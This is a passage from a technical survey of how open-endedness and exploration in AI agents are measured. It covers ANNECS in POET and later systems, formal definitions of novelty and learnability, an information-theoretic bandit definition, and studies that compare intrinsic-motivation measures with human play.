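Suppose a system creates ten environments, of which three are too easy and four are too hard. If it later solves two of the remaining three, ANNECS goes up by two. Environments that are too easy don't count because if existing agents can already solve every new challenge, the system has produced nothing meaningfully new. Requiring the system to later solve an environment excludes impossible challenges.

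Requiring a solution also filters out broken environments. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes a system that builds practice environments for language-model agents from recombined parts. Of 4,662 environments that passed its admission checks, a teacher model solved 71.6% at least once in eight attempts. The other 1,324 looked just as reasonable, and a count of environments created would have included them. In about half of these failures, the success test required something the task didn't specify. Another 23% had missing or inconsistent records and tools. Only a quarter were sound tasks that the teacher couldn't solve.

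### What the Enhanced POET curves show

Wang and colleagues compared the original POET with an enhanced version, running each five times for 60,000 iterations. A single run of the enhanced version took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The two ANNECS curves were similar at first, but the original's levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's kept rising almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after 30,000.

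The original POET describes each course with a few numbers, such as stump height, gap width and roughness, and gradually runs out of new combinations. Enhanced POET instead uses small neural networks that generate the ground point by point and can grow more complicated without limit. It also adds a new measure of novelty and a way of moving agents between courses that needs less computation. Because all of these changed together, the curves alone aren't enough to tell which change mattered. Wang and colleagues also tested the new novelty measure with the old course descriptions. It produced the same diversity and difficulty as the old measure but needed 82% more computation, which supports their view that the richer descriptions made the difference.

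"Enhanced POET" attributes the slowdown after 30,000 iterations to harder courses taking longer to learn, rather than to a shortage of new ones. Plotting ANNECS against the number of courses attempted would help distinguish these explanations, because the curve should straighten if learning time is the cause. The paper also accepts that in a world made only of obstacle courses, the curve will probably go flat eventually, once no new passable course is left to invent.

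In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the later courses were harder. They took three difficult courses from each of the five runs, one each from the early, middle and late stages, and trained new agents directly on these 15 courses with as much computation as POET had used. They also tried a hand-made curriculum that began on flat ground and raised the obstacles in steps of 2%. Both approaches solved some of the early courses but did much worse than POET on the middle and late ones. The rising count therefore reflected increasingly difficult skills, at least in part, though a harder course is not necessarily a new kind of course.

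### Later uses of the count

Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, used ANNECS to compare Enhanced POET with a version in which the agents' neural networks could grow. Enhanced POET's ANNECS score began to rise more slowly after about 13,000 iterations, while the score of their best version with growing networks kept rising at a steady pace. They concluded that agents with a network of fixed size eventually lack the capacity for harder courses.

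The evidence for this explanation is weak. Each method had only two runs, and the winning version generally used fewer network nodes than the others, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of capacity. The methods were also compared over equal numbers of iterations, but the winner needed many more trial runs of its agents and took about three times as long overall, so part of its lead may come from the extra computation.

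ANNECS scores each system's courses against that system's own agents, so two systems can reach the same count with courses of very different difficulty. To check for this, Nasir and colleagues tested each method's recent agents on the 20 latest courses from each of the other methods. The winning version failed on about 10% of them, the lowest failure rate of the four methods.

In *LLM-POET*, Aki, Ikeda and colleagues (2024) replaced Enhanced POET's course generator with a language model. The two versions produced 97 and 95 environments, but these counts are a poor measure of diversity because the program created one new environment in each of 100 rounds. As a control, they trained new agents on every environment separately, without transfer between environments, and measured how much further the agents from the full system travelled. The average gain was 1.11 with the language model and 0.83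 without it, each with an uncertainty of 0.42. They interpret the 34% difference as a sign of more diverse environments, but it is well within the uncertainty, and a larger gain could also mean that the environments were harder.

ANNECS needs some adaptation for a single exploring agent, because in POET it counts what a population of specialists achieves. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, object that POET has no clear way to reuse the specialists' knowledge on unseen tasks. An evaluator could instead save copies of one agent throughout training. A new goal would count if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the saved copies and the agent later learned to reach it.

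### Variants of one obstacle

The two conditions in ANNECS concern only difficulty and success, even though its name includes the word "novel". If agents can step over stumps up to a height of 1.0, a course with stumps of 1.1 is hard but learnable, so it counts once an agent crosses it. Raising the stumps by 0.1 at a time until they reach 2.0 would increase the count by ten, although most people would see one kind of obstacle. A system that raised them by 0.5 at a time would add only two to the count for the same progress.

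How well a system avoids this depends on how it measures novelty when it chooses which courses to add. The original POET used the distance between the courses' descriptions, averaged over the five nearest neighbours, so a course with a taller stump automatically counted as more novel. Enhanced POET compares how the agents rank on each course. An agent that walks with one leg raised may come last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first among high stumps. Ranks run from −0.5 to 0.5, so if three agents rank in opposite orders on two courses, the distance between the courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. If the agents rank in the same order on both, the distance is 0, however different the courses look.

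This test is clever because it needs no description of the obstacles, but it doesn't fully exclude variants of existing ones. Before ranking, the method treats all very low scores alike and all very high scores alike. A slightly taller stump that stops half of the previously successful agents can therefore change the ranking without being a new kind of obstacle. The system also admits the most novel courses available, even if none of them is very novel.

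Variants are also a problem for systems that choose tasks by how much an agent can learn from them. *OMNI* (2023) warns that "endless variations of uninteresting tasks" can distract such a system, and uses a language model to make boring tasks a thousand times less likely to be chosen. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has language models write new tasks and environments as code for a simulated robot. It also adds a third condition to ANNECS, which is that a language model must judge the task interesting compared with those already solved.

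In five training runs, this stricter count kept rising for OMNI-EPIC and rose significantly higher than for versions without an archive of earlier tasks or without a filter for interesting ones. The comparison with the unfiltered version is partly circular, because a language model judged what was interesting both when selecting OMNI-EPIC's tasks and when scoring them. The runs were also short; in one, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6. Success was uncertain too, because the automatic test for it agreed with human judgements only 72.7% of the time.

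A judge of interest may also accept variants. In a longer OMNI-EPIC run, which assumed that the robot could learn every task, one group of tasks all involved fetching objects and bringing them back, but differed in the setting, the number of objects and the time limit. OMNI-EPIC presents these as interesting variations, which is reasonable for training a robust robot, but an evaluator could also count them as one kind. It is safer to group the environments or goals that pass ANNECS into kinds, using a rule written in advance, and to plot the number of kinds next to the original count. In the stump example, ANNECS would rise by ten and the number of kinds by at most one.

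### Hintze's walkers and Taylor's reply

Arend Hintze's grid walkers, mentioned earlier as a case of exploratory novelty, are the best-known example of measures that rise while behaviour stays dull. All the agents start at the centre, and each follows its own genome of *left*, *right* and *forward* symbols. Agents that cross the same square share its points equally. A good route therefore loses value as it spreads through the population, and selection keeps favouring different ones.

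Hintze measured complexity as the size of each genome after it was compressed with Zlib. To measure diversity, he drew one genome at random from each run and averaged the *Levenshtein distance* between pairs, which is the fewest symbols that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one genome into the other. Both measures kept rising, and complexity rose exponentially.

A choice among three symbols carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits, so the compressed size can keep growing exponentially only if the genomes get exponentially longer. A thousand random symbols need about 200 bytes, while a thousand repetitions of *forward* compress to almost nothing, so aimless wandering scores higher under Zlib than moving straight ahead. Longer genomes also leave more room for differences between runs. A good control would be random genomes of the same lengths. If they scored as high as the evolved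 ones, the measures would reflect length and disorder rather than anything the agents had learned to do.

Hintze, by contrast, argued that his model met every requirement researchers had proposed for open-ended evolution, so the requirements must be too weak. He thought evolving systems are exciting because their solutions are complex, not because the systems are open-ended. He concluded that researchers should define the complexity and diversity they want, and that open-endedness might then follow naturally.

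Taylor agrees that complexity and diversity need better definitions but rejects the rest. He disputes that the model meets all the requirements, some of which he had proposed, and argues that reaching a given level of complexity is a different goal from continuing to innovate. For example, Tierra, an early simulation of evolving computer programs, soon produced complex and diverse agents, but significant innovations eventually stopped appearing. That stall prompted researchers to study open-ended evolution, and a test based on a complexity threshold could have missed it.

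Taylor argues that open-ended evolution needs both continued exploration of a space of possibilities and the discovery of "door-opening" states that lead to a larger space. Hintze's model has a limited form of the first, because a route's value depends on what the other agents do. It lacks the second, because its world has no physical laws through which the agents' fixed movements could have new effects, so the agents only find more walks, however long their genomes get.

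Taylor's diagnosis seems right, and it explains something that better definitions of complexity would not. But it comes from reading the model's rules, and an evaluator often can't tell what a learning agent could do by reading its program. Measures made for the system being studied can help. Channon and colleagues describe a study of evolving artificial chemistry that began with general activity measures and then added specific ones to analyse individual innovations. According to that study, any work on open-endedness will need both steps. For Hintze's agents, even a short list of kinds of behaviour, such as walking, blocking another agent and moving an object, would have produced a discovery curve that went flat after the first entry.

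An agent with a fixed set of actions can still make door-opening discoveries. Crafter has only 17 actions, but stones interact with water and arrows, so Hafner's agent could place them both to cross lakes and to shield itself. An evaluator can test whether such a discovery made others possible by disabling it and training the agent again. If an agent that can't build bridges never finds the kinds of behaviour that earlier agents found on the far shore, the bridge was a door-opening discovery.

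## Formal tests of open-endedness

Open-endedness concerns what an agent would go on to find, but a discovery curve shows only what it has found so far. Several researchers have defined open-endedness precisely enough to prove whether a given system has it, though they disagree about what has to continue for a system to count as open-ended.

### Always another new token

Sigaud and colleagues define open-endedness for any process that generates *tokens* over time. A token can be almost anything, such as a goal, a trajectory or a policy. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for every time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process generates a token new to that observer.

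An open-ended process may repeat itself for a million steps between new tokens. But it must always produce another new one eventually, so it can't have a finite number of distinct tokens. This excludes an agent that switches forever among the same few policies.

Sigaud and colleagues give two trivial examples of open-endedness. One agent sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3. Another aims for ever higher speeds that approach its maximum but never reach it. Both are open-ended for an observer who treats every number or speed as new. Possible remedies are to use a more demanding observer or to require new *goal spaces*, for example a move from goals about positions to goals about relations between objects. They concede that a process could generate a trivial variety of spaces too, so whether it counts as open-ended still depends heavily on the observer.

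### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define "new" in terms of prediction. A system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as an agent's recorded behaviours. The observer studies the artifacts up to time t and then predicts a later one, the artifact at time T. The loss ℓ(t,T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is open-ended for this observer if its expected loss meets two conditions:

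- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that ℓ(t,T′) > ℓ(t,T).
- *Learnability*: for every T and all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′,T) < ℓ(t,T).

Novelty means that for an observer who stops learning at time t, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A simple loss that meets both conditions is ℓ(t,T) = T − t. After the observer has studied ten artifacts, the loss is 5 for the fifteenth and 10 for the twentieth, and it keeps rising for later artifacts. If the observer studies two more, the loss for the fifteenth falls from 5 to 3. Two other losses each meet only one condition.

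| Loss ℓ(t,T) | What it could describe | Novelty | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − t | Artifacts that build on earlier ones | Yes | Yes |
| 1 + 1/t | Random noise from one fixed source | No | Yes |
| T | Ever stranger television channels with nothing in common | Yes | No |

With fixed noise, the observer learns how common each picture is, so the loss falls from 1.1 after ten artifacts to 1.01 after a hundred. But at any given t, the loss is the same for all future artifacts, so later ones are no harder to predict. The definition therefore excludes the noisy television that inflates simpler measures. Switching between unrelated channels may keep surprising the observer, but watching earlier channels doesn't help to predict later ones. The table covers the case where the channels get stranger. If they come at random from the same pool, the expected loss stays flat, so novelty fails as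 well as learnability.

The two conditions also exclude counting, at least for an observer who has worked out the rule, because that observer predicts every later number correctly.

However, some aimless behaviour meets both conditions. Suppose an agent on an endless line keeps taking one step left or right at random, and the observer predicts its position. The best prediction is the place where the observer last saw the agent, and the average squared error is T − t. A random walk is therefore open-ended for this observer, although most people would see a single kind of behaviour. An observer who predicted the kind of behaviour would answer "walking" every time and find nothing novel. The loss depends on what the observer has to predict, so anyone using the definition still has to choose a good descriptor.

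The increases in loss can also become negligible. For example, if ℓ(t,T) = 1 − 1/(T − t + 1), both conditions hold, but the loss is 0.99 for an artifact 99 steps ahead and stays below 1 for all later artifacts.

### Why the observer matters

Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could not learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of flight could understand them but would find nothing new. A student of aerospace engineering could find the designs both novel and learnable, so the system is open-ended for the student.

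The same applies to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level. Hughes and colleagues treat the successive policies from training as artifacts. Experts find these policies novel because they win with moves that professionals would rarely play, and learnable because people who study the moves do better against the program. The play eventually becomes too unusual for an average player to learn from. An oracle that already knew perfect play, and predicted only each policy's win rate against it, would find none of the policies novel.

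Open-endedness also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a suitable order may find them open-ended for a while, but will eventually start to forget. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder. Learnability then fails because the reader's forgetting prevents a longer history from helping.

Hughes and colleagues argue that this dependence doesn't make the definition arbitrary, because anyone can test a claim of open-endedness once the observer is fixed. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favours simple ones. No computer can carry out that method exactly, so an evaluator can't use it to decide whether the observer should be a student or a language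 model.

Even a suitable observer can't tell from the two conditions how thoroughly an agent has explored. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be open-ended and still miss large parts of the space. For example, researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

### What a finite run can show

No finite run can prove or disprove that an agent will keep finding new kinds of behaviour forever. If its world contains exactly a million kinds and it finds one every hour, its discovery curve will be a straight line for 114 years and then go flat. But a long flat stretch doesn't prove that discovery has ended, since a new kind might appear the next day.

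Sigaud and colleagues suggest extrapolating from the rate at which an agent discovers goals. They would count the agent as open-ended if the total number of goals grows logarithmically, linearly or faster, but not if it approaches a constant. This is a reasonable way to make a forecast, but the agent with a million kinds would pass this test for more than a century.

A single clear case in which more history made an artifact harder to predict would refute the learnability condition on ℓ(t,T). The novelty condition can't be refuted by a finite run, because a less predictable artifact may appear after the run ends.

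Hughes and colleagues therefore add a time horizon, τ. A system is *finitely open-ended* with horizon τ if it meets the conditions for t and T below τ. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Training favoured tasks from which AdA could learn a lot, and AdA gradually became able to handle a wider range of environments it had not trained in. Novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the size of AdA's neural network, and conclude that AdA was finitely open-ended with a horizon of about one month. They think that with ten times as much computing, it would almost certainly no longer qualify.

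They infer this from published results on AdA's abilities, without measuring any observer's prediction losses. A horizon measured in months also depends on computer speed, so an evaluator should give it in environment steps as well.

The finite version can't be tested as written, because novelty requires each artifact to be followed by one that is harder to predict, and nothing follows the last artifact in the run. If T′, the time of the later artifact, has to fall within the horizon, every system fails, and if it can fall outside, the run can't show whether the system meets the requirement. A workable rule would require a harder-to-predict later artifact only for each T in, say, the first 80% of the run.

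### Information that improves performance

An agent can keep surprising an observer in learnable ways without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise this objection to both definitions in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, and Sigaud and colleagues had already named it as the main limitation of theirs. Zhu and Van Roy instead ask whether an agent must keep acquiring useful information to keep improving.

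They study *bandits*, which are among the simplest environments in reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and nothing else changes. An unknown quantity θ determines how much each action pays on average. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is the least information about the environment needed to reach it:

B(ρ) = the minimum of I(θ;A), over all ways of choosing an action A with an expected reward of at least ρ.

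Here I(θ;A) is the mutual information between θ and the chosen action, so its minimum measures how much the choice must depend on facts about the environment. (Strictly, this minimum is an infimum, which a choice may approach but not reach.) Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, with each equally likely to be the good one. Pressing at random gives an average reward of 0.5 and needs no information. An average reward of 0.75 needs at least 0.13 nats, and getting 1 every time needs ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

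An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its expected reward, averaged over the first T steps, grow at least in proportion to T. An environment with only 1,000 actions can't be open-ended, because specifying one action takes at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, and the bit-equivalent never exceeds that figure. The agent may still learn far more than 6.9 nats about its environment. If rewards have no random error, a single action can reveal a number to infinitely many decimal places, but most of that information doesn't help the agent choose its actions.

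An infinite number of actions isn't enough for open-endedness either. If their average rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the averaged bit-equivalent after T steps is at most ln T, which is 6.9 nats after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million. This is because the agent has tried at most T actions by then, and the only information it needs is which of them to repeat.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that is open-ended, the "insatiable linear bandit". It is like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% have positive values. At each step, the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. Turning on none earns 0. The agent can always gain more reward by learning about more switches. If it knew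 the values of the first 100, it could earn about 8.3 per step on average, and if it knew the first 1,000, it could earn about 83.

Standard methods fail in this environment. Thompson sampling, for example, draws one plausible set of values from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if they were true. In every draw, infinitely many untested switches look good, so the method has no valid action to choose. Limiting the agent to the first 100 switches solves that problem but caps the bit-equivalent at 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent that gradually considers more switches can achieve linear growth, and that no agent can do better here.

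The proof shows that an agent can keep learning useful things forever, but every discovery in this environment is another switch worth turning on, so an evaluator who distinguishes kinds from variants would probably count only one kind of discovery. In another version, each step ends in success or failure, and turning on good switches raises the chance of success. That version is also open-ended, even though the chance of success can't exceed 100%, so an agent could qualify by endlessly reducing an already tiny failure rate.

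The definition also requires a reward, which an agent exploring on its own doesn't have. An evaluator could choose a reward afterwards, but the result would depend on that choice, just as the island agents' ranking would.

Zhu and Van Roy leave environments with changing states to future work, and the extension isn't straightforward. Crafter has 17 actions, so one choice carries at most ln 17 (about 2.8) nats of information. If a fixed plan for a 10,000-step episode counted as a single action, the limit would be about 28,000 nats. No agent is likely to reach that limit, but it is finite, so Crafter would still not be open-ended under a literal reading.

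### Testing with people or a language model

Hughes and colleagues propose applying their definition by asking people to judge novelty and learnability, asking a language model to do so, or training a statistical model on the artifacts as they appear. Ratings from people or a language model are easy to collect, but the statistical model's predictions are closer to the definition.

A prediction test could divide an agent's log into five equal stretches and describe each achievement in a fixed format. The observer reads the early stretches, then sees ten descriptions, one of which comes from a later stretch of the same log and nine from other agents' logs. The observer gives each description a probability of being the right one, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct description. An observer with no idea gives each a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. The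 average losses might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Stretches already seen | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 | Stretch 4 | Stretch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 and 2 | | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 to 3 | | | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 to 4 | | | | 0.8 |

Each row tests novelty. In the top row, stretch 4 is easier to predict than stretch 3, which is allowed because stretch 5 is harder than both. Each column tests learnability, and the loss falls in every column as the observer sees more. As a control, the evaluator can shuffle the stretches and repeat the test. If the losses still rise along the rows, the order of the agent's discoveries didn't cause the rise. When losses get close to 2.30, the test needs more candidates because it can no longer detect much more novelty.

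Before the run, the evaluator has to fix the observer, the format of the descriptions, the length of the stretches, the source of the wrong answers, the loss and the horizon. Hughes and colleagues insist that the loss be fixed without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's artifacts and judge invented ones instead.

Strict learnability requires the expected loss to fall with every extra artifact. One run can't establish this because of chance variation, so the evaluator should average over several runs of the same agent. Hughes and colleagues also offer a weaker condition, which allows more history to fail to reduce the loss, but only with a probability below a small number δ, such as 0.05.

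People can't forget what they have just read, and the ten descriptions contain information about later stretches. The safest design therefore uses new people for each of the table's ten cells, or 200 people at 20 per cell. A language model is much cheaper because it can start afresh each time. But its training data may already cover the game, and a long log may exceed what it can use, just as it may exceed the Wikipedia reader's memory. The evaluator should also keep the same model version and prompt throughout.

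Several projects have tried parts of a formal test of open-endedness. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a model trained on images and text in place of a human observer. The method compares each image from a simulation with the most similar earlier one, and searches for simulations in which this similarity is low on average. This score measures novelty, but not whether earlier images help predict later ones.

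*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) measures a form of learnability. Its image generator earns more reward the further a second model's loss falls after limited training, so an image has to be unfamiliar but quick to learn. The reward doesn't test whether learning from one image helps with the next. *ROTATE* (2025), a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, uses both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions to describe its training system as open-ended.

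*TerraLingua* (2026) illustrates why novelty scores need a second test. In its simulation, language-model agents produce written artifacts, and another language model rates their novelty on a fixed scale from 0 to 5. Two versions of the simulation had higher rates of novelty than the standard one but scored lower on complexity, at 0.63 and 0.60 against 0.68. After also checking how far artifacts built on earlier ones, *TerraLingua* concludes that the extra novelty was mostly noise. Its criteria for open-endedness are persistence, long lines of descent and rising complexity, as well as novelty.

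### Whether measurement misses the point

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who study artificial life, doubt that anyone should try to quantify open-endedness. Any measure relies on a model of what a system does, and they argue that an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, where the measure no longer applies. They would rather focus on the mechanisms that produce innovation. Hughes and colleagues, however, consider measurement both possible and important.

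In the artificial-chemistry study mentioned earlier, which added specific measures to general ones, Stepney and Hickinbotham base their argument on Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are small programs. According to Channon and colleagues, an arms race between parasites and their hosts in Stringmol produced a range of innovations.

Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, concludes that the tools for analysing an open-ended system must be open-ended themselves. She also argues that many simulations can't be open-ended, because their fixed code determines in advance what is possible. Programs that can rewrite their own code might qualify. By this standard, an agent in an ordinary video game could not count as open-ended, whatever it did. That seems too strict for judging exploration, because fixed code can allow more possibilities than any observer will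 ever see.

The doubt about measures is harder to answer. Unlike a checklist, an observer who learns to predict artifacts doesn't need a list of kinds and can adapt to unexpected behaviour. But the format of the log still limits what the observer can notice. If the log contains only an agent's position, the observer won't know when the agent starts making tools.

The evaluator could add tools to the log once someone notices them, as Stepney and Hickinbotham added measures for Stringmol. But this conflicts with Hughes and colleagues' rule that the loss be fixed before anyone knows the system. A practical compromise is to keep the original measure for comparing agents and test any new measure on fresh runs, not the ones used to design it.

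## Comparing the measures with achievement, human play and later use

A measure fixed in advance may not track anything people care about. One way to check is to calculate it for many agents and compare the results with something easier to interpret, such as game scores, the behaviour of human players, or success on later tasks.

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) made an early comparison of this kind. They stored the complete training histories of several agents and calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment afterwards. This takes much less compute than training a new agent for every measure, and the same behaviour can be scored in several ways.

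### Three measures on recorded behaviour

The study used seven agents. One did nothing, and one chose its actions at random. A third learned from the game's score using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other four used ICM or RND, each with and without the game's score. These two curiosity methods reward an agent for observations that a neural network predicts badly.

The agents played three Atari games and a Minecraft task in which they had to collect wood. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and in Seaquest, steers a submarine among enemies. Montezuma's Revenge requires long sequences of precise moves through many rooms. The two ICM agents did not play Minecraft, so there were 26 pairs of agent and game, with 2.1 billion steps in total.

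The descriptor was a screenshot shrunk to 8 by 8 squares with four shades of grey. From the logs, Matusch and colleagues counted how often each image and action led to each next image, then calculated three numbers for every pair:

- *Entropy* is the entropy of the images the agent saw.
- *Information gain* is the drop in uncertainty about which image follows each combination of image and action. The calculation starts with every next image equally likely and updates this belief once for each distinct transition in the log.
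- *Empowerment* is how much the next image reveals about the action the agent took, H(A|S) − H(A|S,S′), where S is the current image, A the action and S′ the next image.

This estimate of empowerment works badly when images rarely repeat. If an image appears only once, the log has only one action for it, so H(A|S) is 0 and the image adds nothing to the estimate, however much control the agent had. The random agent in Minecraft had an entropy of 16.2 nats, equivalent to about 11 million equally common images in 12 million frames. Nearly every image was new, so the agent's low empowerment (0.08 nats, against 0.11 to 0.34 for the three learning agents) may be due more to the lack of repeated images than to a lack of control.

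The table gives each measure's correlation with the game's reward and then with similarity to human players. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| | Entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 pairs | 0.54 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.79 | 0.41 / 0.66 |
| Breakout | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.48 / 0.93 |
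| Seaquest | 0.28 / 0.89 | 0.22 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.44 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 / 0.83 | 0.03 / 0.65 | 0.00 / 0.56 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.74 |

Entropy has the highest correlation with reward in the pooled results, at 0.54, but 26 pairs are too few to establish the order of the three measures. Even if all the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.77, which includes the correlations for the other two.

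How well the measures track reward also differs greatly between games. In Montezuma's Revenge, none of them correlates strongly with reward. RND earned about twenty times as much reward there with the game's score as without it, but its entropy was lower. In Minecraft, entropy has a correlation of 0.98 with reward, but this mostly reflects the gap between the agent that did nothing, which earned 0, and the four active agents, which all earned between 0.0011 and 0.0013 per step.

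Entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95, so each added little to the other. This is unsurprising because an agent that sees more distinct images will usually record more distinct transitions. Empowerment had a correlation of 0.66 with entropy and 0.55 with information gain. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains that empowerment combines control with the variety of outcomes an agent can reach, and this variety may account for some of the correlation with entropy.

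Information gain also depends heavily on how the evaluator calculates it. When Matusch and colleagues updated the belief with every repeat of a transition instead of once per distinct transition, information gain's correlation with reward fell from 0.49 to −0.44, and its correlation with human similarity fell from 0.79 to −0.36. They justify counting each transition once on the grounds that these games are nearly deterministic, so a repeat teaches the agent little. That is reasonable for these games, but an evaluator who reports information gain without the formula omits a detail that can reverse the result.

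### How far similarity to people follows from coverage

Matusch and colleagues conclude that the three measures capture human behaviour better than task reward does. Their measure of human similarity compares the set of distinct images the agent saw, A, with the set that human players saw, H:

similarity = (images in both A and H) / (images in A or H or both).

This score depends on how many distinct images an agent sees, as well as on how much they overlap with the human ones. If the human recordings contain 1,000 distinct images, an agent that sees only ten can't score above 1%, even if people saw all ten. An agent that sees very little will therefore score low on both similarity and entropy. An agent that sees 500 of the human images and 500 others scores 500/1,500, or 33%. Seeing many images that people didn't see also lowers the score, so an agent that sees all 1,000 human images and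 99,000 others scores 1%.

The agent that did nothing is exactly such a case, and it has a large effect on the results. Recalculating the correlation between entropy and human similarity from the published scores, without this agent, gives much lower figures:

| Game | All seven agents | Without the agent that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.05 |

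The similarities published for Minecraft have too few digits for a reliable recalculation, but RND without the game's score had both the highest similarity and the lowest entropy of the four active agents.

The highest similarity in each game was only 3.5% in Breakout, 1.2% in Montezuma's Revenge, 0.4% in Seaquest and 0.004% in Minecraft. The Minecraft figure corresponds to a few hundred shared images at most, out of about 12 million frames from the agent and 460,000 from people. It's hard to call any of these agents human-like on that basis.

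A second similarity measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, partly addresses the objection about coverage because it compares how often each image appears, not only whether it appears. With this measure, the correlations were 0.77 for entropy, 0.67 for information gain and 0.66 for empowerment, so the result doesn't depend entirely on counting unique images. But this measure also doesn't account for the order of events or the players' actions, and the comparison still includes the agent that did nothing. Matusch and colleagues add that the human players' instructions are unclear, so they may have been playing for points rather than exploring.

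The study is good evidence that entropy can distinguish an active agent from an inert one, but much weaker evidence that it ranks active agents by how closely they resemble people.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents more directly, using Hafner's game Crafter. The study analysed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged eight to twelve, who played for up to 20 minutes. A short video explained the controls, but nobody told the players about achievements or showed them a score.

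The researchers also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, with 13 runs per kind. APT received rewards for the entropy of the states it visited, and NovelD for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar states. Reward received a point the first time it unlocked each achievement in an episode, plus small rewards and penalties for changes in health. A random agent served as a baseline.

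Five scores measured how much each player or agent had explored:

- The *mean achievement score* is the average share of achievements unlocked per episode.
- The *map coverage score* is the average share of the map visited per episode.
- The *overall achievement score* is the share of achievements unlocked at least once in all episodes together.
- The *breadth score* counts achievements level by level, from those without prerequisites upwards, and stops at the first incomplete level.
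- The *depth score* is the level of the deepest achievement reached.

Adults scored higher than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five measures, and higher than children on all but breadth. The Reward agent matched the adults on the mean achievement score, which is close to what it trained on. Agents needed more than a hundred times as many steps as people to perform similarly. Prior knowledge probably explains part of this gap, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft.

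Scoring breadth and depth separately showed a difference between children and adults that a single total would have hidden. Among children, the scores had a correlation of 0.51, mostly because weaker players scored low on both. Among adults, the correlation was −0.27, which is not statistically significant, and some good players went deep while others tried many different things.

Lidayan and colleagues calculated the intrinsic measures from a much smaller description of the game than a screenshot. A state consisted of what the player was facing, the contents of the inventory, and any increase in health, food, water or energy, so facing a tree while holding two pieces of wood was the same state wherever the tree stood. They also left out movement to concentrate on attempts to change the world.

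Entropy was calculated from the share of visits that each of these states received. Information gain was based on the sum of ln(1 + N) over all combinations of state and action, where N is the number of times the player had tried that combination. The score was how much this sum rose per action in each episode, averaged over episodes. Empowerment was the most information that a choice of action could convey about the next state, summed over all states. Untried actions were treated as having completely unpredictable results, so an action's influence could raise the score only after the player had discovered it.

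Entropy and empowerment both had significant positive correlations with people's achievement scores, but information gain did not. Lidayan and colleagues plot these correlations and mark which are significant, but give no coefficients, so their strength can't be compared with the figures from Atari and Minecraft. Part of the correlation with entropy also comes from how states are described. Most achievements add something to the inventory or raise a status level, so unlocking one usually creates a new state, which tends to raise entropy.

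The researchers suggest that information gain did worse because a player can raise it by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions have no effect. Another possible explanation is that information gain is averaged over actions, so playing longer can lower it. Suppose one player tries ten new actions and quits, gaining ln 2, or 0.69, per action. A second player does the same, then plays another episode with five new actions and five repeats. That episode averages 0.55 per action, so the second player's overall average falls to 0.62, although that player has learned everything the first did and more. Entropy and empowerment are calculated from the player's whole experience, so longer play doesn't lower them in this way.

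An earlier abstract of the project, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023), reported a significant correlation between information gain and human success, so the finding against information gain is less settled than the one for the other two measures.

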